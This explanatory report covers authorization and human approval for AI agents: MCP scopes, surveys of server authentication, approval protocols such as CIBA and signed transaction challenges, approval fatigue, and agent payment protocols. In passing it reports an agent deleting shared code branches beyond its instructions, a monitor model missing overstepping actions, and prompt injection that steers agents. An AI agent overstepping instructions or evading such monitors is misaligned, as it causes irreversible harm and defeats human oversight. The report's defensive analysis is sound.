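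Access can also grow during a task through step-up authorization, in which the client asks for further permission when an action needs more than its token allows. The client requests the scopes the new action needs along with all those it has already requested. An agent that starts with "read events" and then has to create an event requests two scopes. If it later has to delete an event, it requests three. The rule is meant to preserve permissions that other actions still need, but it never removes a scope, so an agent that deletes one event may be able to delete others for as long as it keeps renewing its access.

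The July 2026 version is also inconsistent about what *R* contains. One passage refers to scopes the authorization server previously granted, while the step-up procedure refers to scopes the client previously requested. Suppose the client requested all six scopes, the user allowed only reading and creating, and the agent now has to delete an event. If *R* contains the granted scopes, the client requests three scopes, but if *R* contains the requested scopes, the client requests all six again, including three that the user refused and the agent still doesn't need.

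### What deployed servers do

Three studies have measured authentication on remote MCP servers. None of them covers local servers.

| Study | Sample | Date | No authentication | Static keys | OAuth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | Published May 2026 | 40.55% | 29.00% | 30.45% |
| Padilla | 414 servers tested | July 2026 | Not given for this sample | Not given | 8.2% |
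| Sohail | 76 reachable servers from two directories | June 2025, according to Sohail | 9% | Not separated | Not separated |

Zhou and colleagues' count is the best general estimate. They searched two databases of Internet-connected machines, found 28,715 candidates and kept those that responded as MCP servers. A manual check of 100 found one mistake. The databases tend to miss servers behind firewalls and content delivery networks, so the true share with authentication could be higher.

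The much lower OAuth figure comes from *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), in which 380 of 414 servers lacked OAuth. Padilla excluded servers that answered the opening message with an authentication error, as a well-protected server often would, so the sample is tilted towards servers with weak protection. Some servers without OAuth used keys, so they weren't open to everyone. In Padilla's scan of 21 July, 106 of 464 servers (about 23%) let anyone call their tools without credentials.

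Most of the unauthenticated servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one, which its owner had meant for internal use, gave access to more than 5,000 internal customer records, including names, phone numbers and addresses. Padilla found 687 tools that appeared, from their names and descriptions, to run commands on the server's computer without requiring credentials.

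*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) points out that some of the systems behind MCP servers accept only static keys. This is a good reason for an MCP server to hold a key for such a system, but a weaker reason for it to accept one from agents, because the two connections can use different credentials. Keys are simpler for a server with a single user, but unlike OAuth, they provide no standard way for many users to log in and give consent.

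Servers did not always enforce existing requirements. MCP has required PKCE since March 2025, yet 81 of the 119 servers tested in depth accepted requests without it or with its weaker "plain" mode. Using PKCE correctly in the client doesn't solve this, because an attacker can create a separate request without it. Zhou and colleagues compare this with the 2022 tests of ordinary OAuth providers, where the same kind of downgrade worked against 43% of those that supported PKCE.

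Those 119 servers are not typical of all MCP servers. Zhou and colleagues chose them from 1,118 that advertised open registration, and could not test another 316 because of strict company access controls. Their results are therefore weak evidence about servers that require registration in advance, but they show that servers can fail to enforce a MUST even after adopting OAuth.

Hosting platforms may have more influence than the specification's wording on whether servers require authentication. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) found that 53 of 56 reachable servers on the hosting platform Smithery required authentication and the other 3 failed to connect properly. Of 20 servers hosted elsewhere, 10 required authentication, 7 were open and 3 failed. Smithery puts a shared login system in front of its customers' servers, so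 developers there get protection without building it themselves.

This is a small sample, and developers who care about security may be more likely to choose Smithery. But the contrast fits the earlier cases where a default mattered more than a recommendation. A drawback of the shared login is that outside researchers can't inspect the tools behind it without credentials, so they can't easily check whether a server's tool descriptions contain malicious instructions.

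### Can MCP still change?

MCP is spreading quickly. The July 2026 release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code for building clients and servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that monthly downloads had quadrupled that year to more than 400 million.

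Download counts are a poor measure of lock-in because automated systems may fetch the same package every time they build or test a program. Padilla cites a May 2026 estimate of about 21,000 MCP servers reachable on the public Internet, but that figure excludes local servers and those inside company networks. The number of installations that a change would affect is therefore unknown.

Many public servers don't last long enough to create much lock-in. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 had disappeared three days later. Some may have moved or been offline briefly, but a server that exists for only a few days is easy to replace with one that follows newer rules. Servers with critical flaws seemed to last longer. Only 9 of those 41 had disappeared, or 22%, compared with 42% overall.

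The maintainers also showed in July 2026 that they could still make disruptive changes, by removing the opening handshake and the session identifier that web connections had relied on so that any copy of a server could answer any request. *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026), by the consultancy noze, called the update a migration for anyone running a server in production, because some of the systems that direct traffic to servers would need rewriting.

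These changes were mainly meant to make large services easier to run, which the maintainers said was among developers' most frequent requests. The same release left authorization optional. If the maintainers could replace the way every client and server started a connection, lock-in can't be the main reason they didn't require authorization for servers that handle private data. Public servers that need no login have to be exempt, but that doesn't explain exempting every server.

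Future changes will be slower. The maintainers wrote of the breaking changes, "We don't intend for that to be the norm." The July 2026 release introduced a policy that a feature must be deprecated for at least twelve months before they can remove it. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the policy covers open client registration, so the maintainers can't remove it before July 2027. They have said they will remove it but haven't chosen a version.

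MCP deprecated its original method for web connections in March 2025. The July 2026 release still included the method but deprecated it again under the new policy, with another year before removal. Even if the maintainers remove it as soon as the policy allows, that will be about 28 months after they first deprecated it.

Deployed software also lags behind the specification. In January 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented than the November version. Open registration was a SHOULD for only eight months, but Zhou and colleagues found that 1,118 of 2,428 OAuth servers advertised support for it. They attribute many of the flaws they found to developers implementing just enough to make connections work while the rules kept changing. This supports speed as a cause, although the early rules also recommended open registration, which later caused problems.

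The maintainers have two advantages that OAuth's designers lacked. First, most developers can use the official SDKs instead of writing the security code themselves, so a safer default in the SDKs would reach many new servers. Second, since July 2026, a proposed change to the standard can't become final without a matching test, and the maintainers use the same tests to rate the official SDKs. But these tests don't check whether the operator of a deployed server has turned authorization on.

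The Model Context Protocol's governance rules also let a small group of maintainers decide what to accept, while participants with an interest in authorization can only advise. The maintainers could require authorization for private data without the broad consensus an IETF working group would need. Operators of existing servers could still ignore the new rule, unless the main AI applications and hosting platforms refused to connect to servers that didn't comply.

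## Where a person's approval is enforced

An access token can allow an agent to delete customer records without anyone having approved the particular deletion. Suppose an employee asks an agent to remove 200 customers who closed their accounts last year. The agent searches the customer database, makes a list and calls the deletion tool. It may have misread the dates and listed 200 current customers, but the database would still accept the call because the agent's token includes the scope "delete records".

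A person who saw the list first might catch the mistake. The agent's application can show them the list, the authorization server can contact them, or the database can reject any deletion that lacks proof of approval.

### A prompt in the application

The simplest method is a prompt in the application that runs the agent. With MCP, it works like this:

1. The model selects the deletion tool and fills in the 200 record numbers.
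2. The application shows the user the tool's name and the record numbers, with buttons to allow or deny the call.
3. If the user allows it, the application's MCP client sends the call and the access token to the database's MCP server.
4. The server checks the token and deletes the records.

Step 2 is only a recommendation. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), there SHOULD always be a person who can deny a tool call. Clients SHOULD ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, show the user a tool's inputs before sending them and keep a log. The protocol doesn't prescribe an interface or define which operations are sensitive. The protocol's overview uses stricter wording, saying that users "must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations", but this "must" is in lower case, so it isn't a formal requirement.

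Asking a person before every search would make most agents useless, and an agent that tidies a database overnight has nobody to ask. These are good reasons not to require a prompt every time, but they don't explain why the specification has no firmer rule for deleting customer records than for looking them up.

Applications also cannot easily identify sensitive calls. A server can label a tool as destructive, but clients MUST treat such labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A fixed label also has to cover the tool's worst case, so if one tool both reads and deletes files, an application that relies on the label will request approval before every read. One proposed change to MCP would let the client check how a tool would behave with particular inputs.

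Some products rely on the model to decide when to ask for a person's approval. OpenAI trained Operator, a browser agent released in January 2025, to ask before actions such as purchases. In OpenAI's tests (*Operator System Card*, 2025), it asked in an average of 92% of the cases that called for confirmation, and in the rest the action would have gone ahead without approval.

The database can't detect a missing prompt, because it receives the same call in step 3 whether the user read the list, clicked "allow" without reading it, or never saw it.

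### A pause requested by the server

An MCP server can also ask for confirmation itself. The documentation for the official Python SDK, Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, describes tools that need something only the user can provide, such as a choice, a confirmation or a credential. Before July 2026, the server sent its own request to the client in the middle of a call. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), it now ends the call and the client tries again:

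1. The client calls the deletion tool with the 200 record numbers.
2. The server deletes nothing and replies that it needs input. Its reply contains a question, a short form and, if the server needs it, a block of data that records where the call had got to.
3. The application shows the user the question and the name of the server. The user can accept, decline or close the form.
4. The client sends the call again with the user's answer and the unchanged block of data.
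5. The server checks both and deletes the records only if the user accepted.

Any copy of the server can handle step 4, because the block of data contains what it needs to continue. But the data passes through the client, which could alter it. If the data affects authorization, the server MUST protect it against changes and reject it if the integrity check fails. The server SHOULD also tie it to the user, the original call and a short time limit, so that an approval to delete one list can't be used to delete another. Someone could still repeat the same call before the time runs out, so a server that must act only once has to keep its own record, which matters more for a payment than for a deletion.

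According to the Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), clients that let servers ask users questions MUST show which server is asking, offer clear ways to decline or cancel, and let users correct a form before sending it. Explaining what the server wants and why is only a SHOULD.

MCP makes support for these questions optional, and a server MUST NOT send one to a client that hasn't declared support. The database's operator must then either refuse the deletion, which MCP allows, or carry it out without asking. A sending mail server faces a similar choice when the receiving server doesn't offer STARTTLS, and most send the message unencrypted.

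Even with a supporting client, the server has only the client's report that the user accepted. The server can get better evidence by sending the user to a web page that it controls. The client must show the address and get the user's consent before opening the page. An "accept" from the client then means only that the user agreed to visit the page, and the server gets the outcome from the page. The Model Context Protocol presents this mainly as a way to handle passwords, payments and connections to other accounts, but a server could also use it to show the 200 records to a logged-in user.

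### Why a local confirmation is not enough

Under the IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues, an agent MUST NOT treat a confirmation in its own interface as sufficient, and the confirmation MUST be tied to a verifiable grant from the authorization server.

Neither MCP nor the draft requires a person to approve the deletion. MCP says only that someone SHOULD ask the user, and the draft's MUST specifies which record of the user's answer counts. An application could show a perfect prompt before every deletion and still break the draft's rule. An agent could also follow the draft without asking anyone about these 200 records, because its token already covers deletion. Under the draft, the authorization server MAY conclude that a request needs the user's explicit confirmation, and if it does, it SHOULD refuse the request or obtain that confirmation.

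The rule also has no formal force yet. By September 2026 the IETF's WIMSE working group, which deals with how programs identify themselves to each other, had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version, which the group can still change.

### CIBA asks on the user's phone

For approvals that come from the authorization server, the draft points to Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which the OpenID Foundation completed in September 2021. It was meant for situations where someone else operates the device that makes the request. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, give the examples of a call centre, a bank branch and a payment terminal. The same steps work for an agent:

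1. The agent's software tells the authorization server who the user is and requests the scope "delete records". It can add a short message.
2. The authorization server checks the software's identity and returns a reference number.
3. The authorization server contacts the user, typically on their phone. The user proves who they are and accepts or refuses.
4. The agent's software checks back every few seconds until it receives a token or a refusal. The authorization server can also notify it or deliver the token directly.
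5. The agent sends the token to the database with the deletion.

The agent can't create this token itself, so a carelessly written application can't skip asking the person for approval. But this protection works only if the agent didn't already have permission to delete records. An agent that requested every scope when it first connected, as MCP's fallback allows, already holds a token that the database will accept.

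The user may also see very little, because the message in step 1 is optional and should be short. It is meant to show the same code on both devices so that the user knows which request they are answering. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can carry a fuller description and put it in the token, but the agent's software would still write that description. If the agent has mistaken current customers for former ones, the description will probably contain the same mistake.

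Without the extension, the token covers only a scope, so a user who approves removing 200 former customers also allows the agent to delete any other record.

Prompts on a phone can also reach people who didn't expect them. CIBA includes an optional secret code that the user has to give before the authorization server will send a prompt. Microsoft reported in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (2022) that about 1% of people accept the first unrequested simple login prompt they see. To prevent this, it displayed a number on the login screen and had the user type it into the phone, a step it made compulsory for its Authenticator app's login notifications in May 2023. CIBA's matching message serves a similar purpose but is still optional.

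### The gap in the middle of a task

With CIBA, the client has to start the process, so the agent's software must already have determined that it needs approval. In this example, the database is more likely to have the information to determine that, since it can detect that 200 deletions at once is unusual or that some of the customers placed an order yesterday. The database could reject the agent's token for lacking a scope, which would prompt the client to request more access, but a scope doesn't identify 200 particular records.

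Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say it may need further design work. Brian Campbell, who helped write both the draft and CIBA, presented the same problem to the WIMSE group in June 2026. Stride and Richer's meeting notes (2026, *WIMSE Interim*) also record a suggestion that approvals late in a task might be better left to applications, though people disagreed about this.

Leaving mid-task approvals to applications has some advantages, because the application knows what the user originally asked for and can ask immediately in the window where the user is already working. But the answer would then be a local confirmation, which the same draft does not accept as authorization. The draft's rule can still cover mid-task approvals, but only if someone provides a protocol for them.

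Several people have tried to fill this gap. In the meeting's chat log (IETF, 2026), Tom Sato offered a draft in which the agent itself refers a decision to a person during a task. Jeff Lombardo of AWS, who wrote the agent draft with five others, explains in *Assembly Required* that the gap had also led to a proposal for the service, rather than the client, to start the process.

### A signed challenge from the database

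That proposal comes from Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*. It separates the agent, which attempts the deletion, from the client, which deals with the authorization server. The client might be the application on the employee's computer while the agent runs in a data centre. The deletion would work like this:

1. The agent sends the deletion to the database with its existing token and a header indicating that it can handle a challenge.
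2. The database refuses and returns a challenge. This is a signed message that describes the deletion, explains why it needs approval, and contains an expiry time and a transaction number.
3. The agent passes the challenge to the client without changing it.
4. The client checks the signature and may show the details to the user, who can stop here. Otherwise the client sends the challenge to the authorization server.
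5. The authorization server checks the challenge, decides who has to approve the deletion and asks them.
6. If they agree, it issues a token with the same transaction number and a description of the approved deletion. It may narrow the description but not broaden it.
7. The agent tries again with the new token. The database compares the token with the challenge and the request, then deletes the records.

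The main advantage over CIBA is that the database describes the deletion. The client and the authorization server MUST NOT rely on the agent's account of its actions, so an agent that has mixed up two groups of customers can't pass that mistake on to the approver. The approver can also be someone other than the person who gave the agent its task. For customer records, the authorization server might ask a manager or the company's data protection officer.

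The approval covers the exact records only if the database identifies them in the challenge. A description such as "delete 200 customers" would fit any 200 customers. The database could instead list the record numbers or refer to a saved list. The draft allows such a reference, but its only worked example is a payment of £5,000, which an amount and a recipient describe well enough. Application profiles MAY add fields that tie a challenge to the original request, but they are not required to.

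Other protections are optional too. The database SHOULD accept a token only once if the action has serious effects or repeating it would cause a further change. Sender-constrained tokens are RECOMMENDED for such actions, but the draft's example uses a bearer token that lasts two minutes. A thief could use that token only for the approved deletion and only until it expires, so it is much less dangerous if stolen than a token with the scope "delete records".

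An authorization server can also approve a challenge under its own policy without asking anyone. The draft doesn't require the token to name the approver or show whether the approver was a person, so the company would have to find this out from the server's records. Some payment protocols avoid the problem by having the user sign the purchase.

The table compares the methods for the 200 records.

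| Method | Who describes the deletion | Who can refuse | What proof remains | If the application never asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application prompt | The application | The user | The application's log, if it keeps one | The database deletes the records |
| MCP server's question | The server, through the application | The user | An answer that the client passed on | The server receives no answer and can refuse |
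| CIBA | The agent's software, if anyone does | The user | The authorization server's record and a token for a scope | The database refuses, unless the agent already has a suitable token |
| Transaction challenge | The database, in a signed message | The user or another approver | The challenge and a token that matches it | The database refuses, because the old token isn't enough |

The last row assumes that the database requires approval. Under the draft, the database may send a challenge only if the agent has indicated support or the client is already known to handle challenges. The draft doesn't specify what to do with other agents, so an operator who wants the protection has to refuse their large deletions outright. Early on, that would mean refusing large deletions from nearly all agents. The proposal is still an individual draft, and its first version expires on 27 December 2026.

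### Whether people read the prompts

Enforcing approval is useful only if the approver pays attention. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

A high approval rate sounds alarming but is hard to interpret, because most of what an agent proposes is harmless. If one request in 500 were harmful, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.8% of requests. A better measure would be how often people approve harmful requests, but no agent vendor seems to have published it.

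Older research gives better reasons for concern. Windows Vista, released to the public in 2007, showed a permission prompt whenever a program tried to change important settings. Ben Fathi of Microsoft (2008) wrote in *User Account Control* that home users approved 89% of these prompts, and 91% after the first major update. In one study, only 13% of participants could explain in any detail why they had seen a prompt. Microsoft worried that people were answering out of habit, and Windows 7 showed fewer prompts by default.

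*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha et al., 2012) found a similar problem on phones. When installing an application, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions it requested. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. These users may have wanted to protect their data but learned nothing from the permission screen.

People get used to security warnings quickly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) reports brain scans of people looking at these warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that. Warnings that changed their appearance held people's attention for longer. A drop in brain activity doesn't prove that someone will make a worse decision, but it fits what Microsoft saw.

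The best evidence that warnings can work comes from browsers. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users ignored about a quarter of Chrome's malware and phishing warnings and a tenth of Firefox's. They ignored 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty certificates but only a third of Firefox's. The two browsers had different users, and Firefox could remember an exception instead of asking again, so the design of the warnings explains only part of the difference. In both browsers, users heeded most malware and phishing warnings, which were rare and usually meant something was wrong.

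An agent's prompts are more like Vista's. They appear during normal work, and the right answer is nearly always yes.

### Vendors turn to automatic approval

Vendors have responded by making their agents ask less often. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) described "approval fatigue", in which users who constantly click "approve" stop checking what they are approving. It introduced a sandbox for Claude Code that limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach and lets it work within those limits without asking. In Anthropic's own use, this removed 84% of the prompts. By default in 2025, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, could edit files and run commands inside the project folder but had to ask before working elsewhere or using the network.

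In March 2026 Anthropic added "auto mode", in which a separate model reviews actions and blocks those that seem dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic said it added the mode because people approved nearly everything anyway, and some had turned off prompts altogether, which left them with no check. It also described past mistakes that auto mode was meant to catch. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository.

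The reviewing model wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in Anthropic's tests. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. That sample is small, but the miss rate is high when a missed action might delete customer records. Anthropic acknowledged this and advised against using auto mode in place of careful human review where the stakes are high.

Experienced users were also less likely to approve each action themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it approve all its actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concluded that people learn to watch the agent and step in when necessary instead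 of approving each step. It argued that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer.

This argument is plausible for programming, where a developer can usually undo a bad edit. It is weaker for actions that take effect immediately and can't be reversed, because interrupting the agent doesn't help once a user notices that it has deleted the wrong customer records.

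Anthropic and OpenAI also have a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, since an agent that can work unattended for an hour is worth more to customers. But their explanation agrees with research from before these products existed. The vendors' figures come almost entirely from coding agents, whose users tend to understand the commands they are approving. People who use an agent for banking or medical appointments may be worse at judging what they approve.

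### Fewer prompts in better places

The case for fewer prompts can be made with simple arithmetic. Suppose a user will carefully examine *k* prompts a day and click through the rest. The agent would produce *n* prompts, one of which is harmful, and the user has no way of knowing which ones to examine. A filter then removes some of the prompts, and *m* is the chance that it lets the harmful action proceed without asking. If the filter leaves *r* prompts, and *r* is at least *k*, the chance that the user examines the harmful one is

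*P* = (1 − *m*) × *k* / *r*

The results below are for *k* = 5 and *n* = 100. The second and third rows use the 17% miss rate from Anthropic's test only as an illustration.

| Prompts that reach the user | Chance that the filter misses the harmful action | Chance that the user examines it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (no filter) | None | 5% |
| 16 | 17% | 26% |
| 5 | 17% | 83% |

Cutting the prompts from 100 to 16 helps this user unless the filter misses more than 84% of harmful actions. A user who would have read all 100 prompts is worse off, because their chance of seeing the harmful one falls from 100% to 83%. The argument therefore depends on how many people read every prompt, and evidence from Windows and Android suggests few do.

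Field research supports asking selectively. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues studied 131 Android users and trained software to predict whether each would allow a request for data. The software was meant to ask only when it was unsure. It predicted users' decisions correctly 96.8% of the time and made about a quarter as many errors as Android, which asked once and then reused the answer. But it learned what users preferred, which can still be a bad decision.

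An employee who had to approve each of the 200 deletions separately would almost certainly stop reading the prompts. A single prompt asking whether the agent may "delete records" would be quick to answer but wouldn't reveal the mistake. A better prompt would list the records once and show that 37 of the customers had placed an order this month. The database can readily supply that detail, which is a reason to have it ask for approval. It could also keep deleted records for 30 days so that someone could restore them, and then it might not need to ask at all.

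Moving approval to the service can produce too many requests. An agent may use ten services in one task, and if each requires approval for minor actions, the user will receive many similar requests on their phone. The authorization server can reduce these by approving routine actions under a policy, but whoever writes the policy must decide which actions a person should see. A company can do this for its own staff. For consumers, the bank or shop providing the service would probably decide, and it may want more prompts than are useful so that it can blame the customer if something goes wrong.

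With automatic approval in the application and a challenge from the database, the agent could search, sort and draft without interruption, but the database would still stop it before the deletion, whatever mode the application was in. MCP's SHOULD can't provide this because it applies to the application, whose users often want fewer interruptions. The company that owns the records has the most to lose from a wrong deletion, so it has the strongest reason to make the database require approval.

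## Payment protocols that require signed approval

When an agent buys the wrong shoes, the shopper, the shop, a bank or the agent's maker loses a known amount of money. Whoever bears the loss has a reason to want proof of what the shopper approved. If liability leads to stronger defaults, we should expect payment protocols to be stricter than MCP, which only recommends that a person be able to deny a tool call.

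The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is stricter, at least for companies that adopt it. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, releasing version 0.2 at the same time. Two FIDO working groups are continuing work on the specification. AP2's sample agents use simulated payment services, and there seems to be no public count of real purchases made with it.

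### What the user and the merchant sign

Prompt injection is an attack in which text planted in a web page or message steers a language model. The documentation for the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) assumes that nobody can currently prevent it, so implementers have to treat every agent as a potential attacker and can't trust it to record the user's consent. AP2 gives that job to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model. It could be a bank's app, a digital wallet or a separate part of the agent's application.

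The signed records of consent are called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how much it may pay and to whom. It goes to the credential provider, such as the wallet that holds the user's card, and to the merchant's payment processor. When the user is present, a purchase works like this:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout that lists the items, price and terms.
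2. The agent drafts both mandates. Each contains a hash of the signed checkout, so neither works with a different cart.
3. The trusted surface shows the user the purchase, verifies who they are, for example with a fingerprint, and signs the mandates with the user's key.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and gives the agent a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with its own cart.
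6. The payment processor checks the payment mandate and takes the payment.
7. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

The Agent Payments Protocol's core specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires the merchant to have a suitable checkout mandate before it completes the sale. An application can't obtain this mandate without asking the user, unless it controls the signing key.

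### Buying later with a $200 limit

An earlier version of the Agent Payments Protocol listed purchases made while the user is absent as a future plan, and version 0.2 added them. The user now approves a set of conditions, called an open mandate, in advance. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs a closed mandate for that purchase with its own key.

AP2's documentation includes sample records for one such purchase. The user wants a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers, women's size 9, from one shop for at most $200. The open mandates contain these conditions and the agent's public key, and they expire after an hour. The agent finds the sneakers for $199 with 30-day returns.

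| Signature | What it proves | What it leaves to the agent's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted surface, on the open mandates | The signer vouches that the user approved one pair of these sneakers from this shop for up to $200 | How to turn the user's request into these conditions |
| Merchant, on the checkout | The shop offered the sneakers for $199 on these terms | Whether the offer is a good one |
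| Agent, on the closed mandates | Software with the approved key chose this offer | Whether to buy now or wait for a lower price |
| Merchant and processor, on the receipts | Whether they accepted the mandates | Nothing |

The record contains the user's approval of anything up to $200 and the agent's choice of $199. If the user had been present, it would contain their approval of the $199 price itself.

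If the total came to $205, the credential provider would have to refuse the payment. If the cart contained a different model or a second pair, the merchant would have to refuse the sale. Both checks run in ordinary code, so a malicious web page can't bypass them by manipulating the agent. But if the user asked for a men's size 9 and the agent wrote "women's", every signature would still be valid, and only the user could catch the mistake, by reading the approval screen carefully.

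Vaguer requests are harder to check. AP2's documentation gives the example of two concert tickets "close to the main stage", but its standard condition for products is a list of acceptable product numbers. A merchant that can't tell whether it has met the request can ask the user to approve the final cart. A company that receives a condition it doesn't recognise must treat it as unmet, whereas most mail servers send mail unencrypted when STARTTLS is missing.

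### Gaps in the mandates

AP2 leaves several protections optional, even in signed mandates. An open payment mandate must refer to its checkout mandate, but it doesn't have to contain a price limit. AP2 recommends a short lifetime but doesn't require an expiry time.

Duplicate purchases are another weak point. The agent's software must not reuse an open mandate unless the recipient has rejected the previous attempt. The credential provider, card network and payment processor may refuse a second purchase but aren't required to. Preventing duplicates therefore depends mainly on the agent's provider, which is supposed to guard the agent's key with ordinary code that the model can't override.

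The documentation is also inconsistent about how to write amounts of money. It defines the limit for a single purchase as a whole number of cents, so the sneaker mandate contains 20000 for $200. But its example of that limit contains "100.50", which looks like dollars. A payment company that read 20000 as dollars would allow a purchase of up to $20,000.

The most important choice is who signs for the user. In one model, the user holds a digital credential from an issuer that the merchant and payment companies trust, and the trusted surface signs with it. In the other, the company that provides the agent shows the user the mandate and signs with its own key. The sample records for the sneakers use a key labelled as the agent provider's. The second model is easier to adopt because the user doesn't need a credential in advance. But the record proves only that the provider vouched for the user's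 consent, which is weak evidence if the user accuses that provider of buying something they never approved.

AP2's list of threats comes from its own designers. Outside researchers found attacks on an early version of FAPI, the profile for banks, so AP2 probably also has flaws that its designers missed.

AP2 itself is also optional. It can run inside the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which covers the whole purchase from browsing to delivery. The companies steering UCP include Google, Shopify and, since April 2026, Amazon and Microsoft, according to an announcement from the Universal Commerce Protocol (2026). In the August 2026 version of UCP, AP2 mandates apply only if both the shop and the agent's platform declare support. The shop must then sign its checkout, a rule already in the April version of the Universal Commerce Protocol (2026). If either doesn't declare support, the two can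 use the ordinary checkout without mandates.

### The Agentic Commerce Protocol limits the token

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) takes a simpler approach. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* says that Stripe, OpenAI and Meta built ACP, and lists a version from 17 April 2026 as the latest. The project's repository, *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, describes ACP as a beta that OpenAI and Stripe govern as founding maintainers. They were also the first to implement it.

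According to the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) *Architecture*, the buyer reviews and approves the purchase in the agent's interface, and the agent then asks a payment provider for a token. The ACP *Delegate payment* reference requires each request to specify a maximum amount, a currency, a merchant, a checkout session and an expiry time, and limits each token to a single purchase. For the sneakers, the token could be limited to $199 at one shop for one checkout. ACP is stricter on these limits than AP2, which makes the price limit and expiry time optional.

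But the request doesn't include a signature from the buyer. The software that sends it must present a bearer key, but signing the request is optional. The payment provider can check that the shop charged no more than $199, but not that the buyer saw the price or wanted those sneakers. ACP in effect relies on a local confirmation in the agent's application, which Kasselman and colleagues would not count as authorization.

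The *Agentic Commerce Protocol* makes the request signature optional, but Checkout.com, a payment processor, requires its customers to use it in its own interface for the protocol, much as browsers forced websites to encrypt HTTP/2. The signature helps establish which software sent the request, but it doesn't prove that the buyer approved it.

### Visa and Mastercard

Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* says the scheme lets merchants tell Visa-approved agents from malicious bots by checking signatures on their web requests. The signatures follow the same IETF standard that Richer and colleagues want to use for OAuth, so signed requests may reach online shops through a card network before the OAuth working group has agreed on them. The scheme identifies the agent, but knowing that an agent is legitimate doesn't show what its user asked for.

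On 17 September 2026, Mastercard launched a virtual card that an agent can use without checking with the cardholder before each purchase. Sataua (2026) reports in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* that cardholders can cap spending, restrict the agent to certain shops or require approval before checkout. Approval is therefore optional. A system called Verifiable Intent records who authorized the agent and what it was allowed to buy. Mastercard's guide for merchants, *Level 3 Agentic Commerce*, groups Verifiable Intent with systems that are "now live or in advanced standardization". In September, Visa was still deploying its payment product for agents, Visa Intelligent Commerce.

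| Scheme | What it signs or records | What is optional | Who bears the loss from an agent's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The merchant's checkout, the user's approval, the agent's choice and the receipts | A price limit, an expiry time and the use of AP2 itself | AP2 supplies evidence and leaves the decision to payment networks |
| ACP | The limits on a payment token | Signing the request | The seller remains the merchant of record, but ACP has no rule for agents' mistakes |
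| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent's web requests | Whether a merchant uses the scheme | The signature identifies the agent but doesn't settle this |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | The cardholder's instructions | Approval before each purchase | Mastercard hasn't specified this for purchases outside the instructions |

The merchant of record is the business that officially makes the sale, so it normally has to handle refunds and disputed card payments. That doesn't settle whether the shop, the shopper or the agent's maker should pay when a shop correctly delivers something the agent ordered by mistake. According to xpay's documentation, *ACP — Agentic Commerce Protocol*, the protocol doesn't cover refunds or disputes, though this is a weaker source because xpay is a vendor.

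Setting these standards could also be lucrative. Phil Bruno, an executive at the payments company ACI Worldwide, told Sataua, "This is a land grab for infrastructure standards." He thought a company whose standard won could keep commerce within its own system for decades.

### Who pays for a wrong purchase

In an AP2 dispute, the card network can compare what the user approved with what the shop charged. But the specification doesn't cover how long anyone must keep the mandates or how the network obtains them. Only the merchant and the agent's software are expected to have the checkout mandate, which lists the items. A bank that sees only the payment mandate can check the amount but not, for example, whether a pair of shoes was the right size.

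PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. The shopper's grounds for disputing the purchase also depend on whether the card is credit or debit. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, is developing a way for banks, shops and networks to look up what the shopper authorized.

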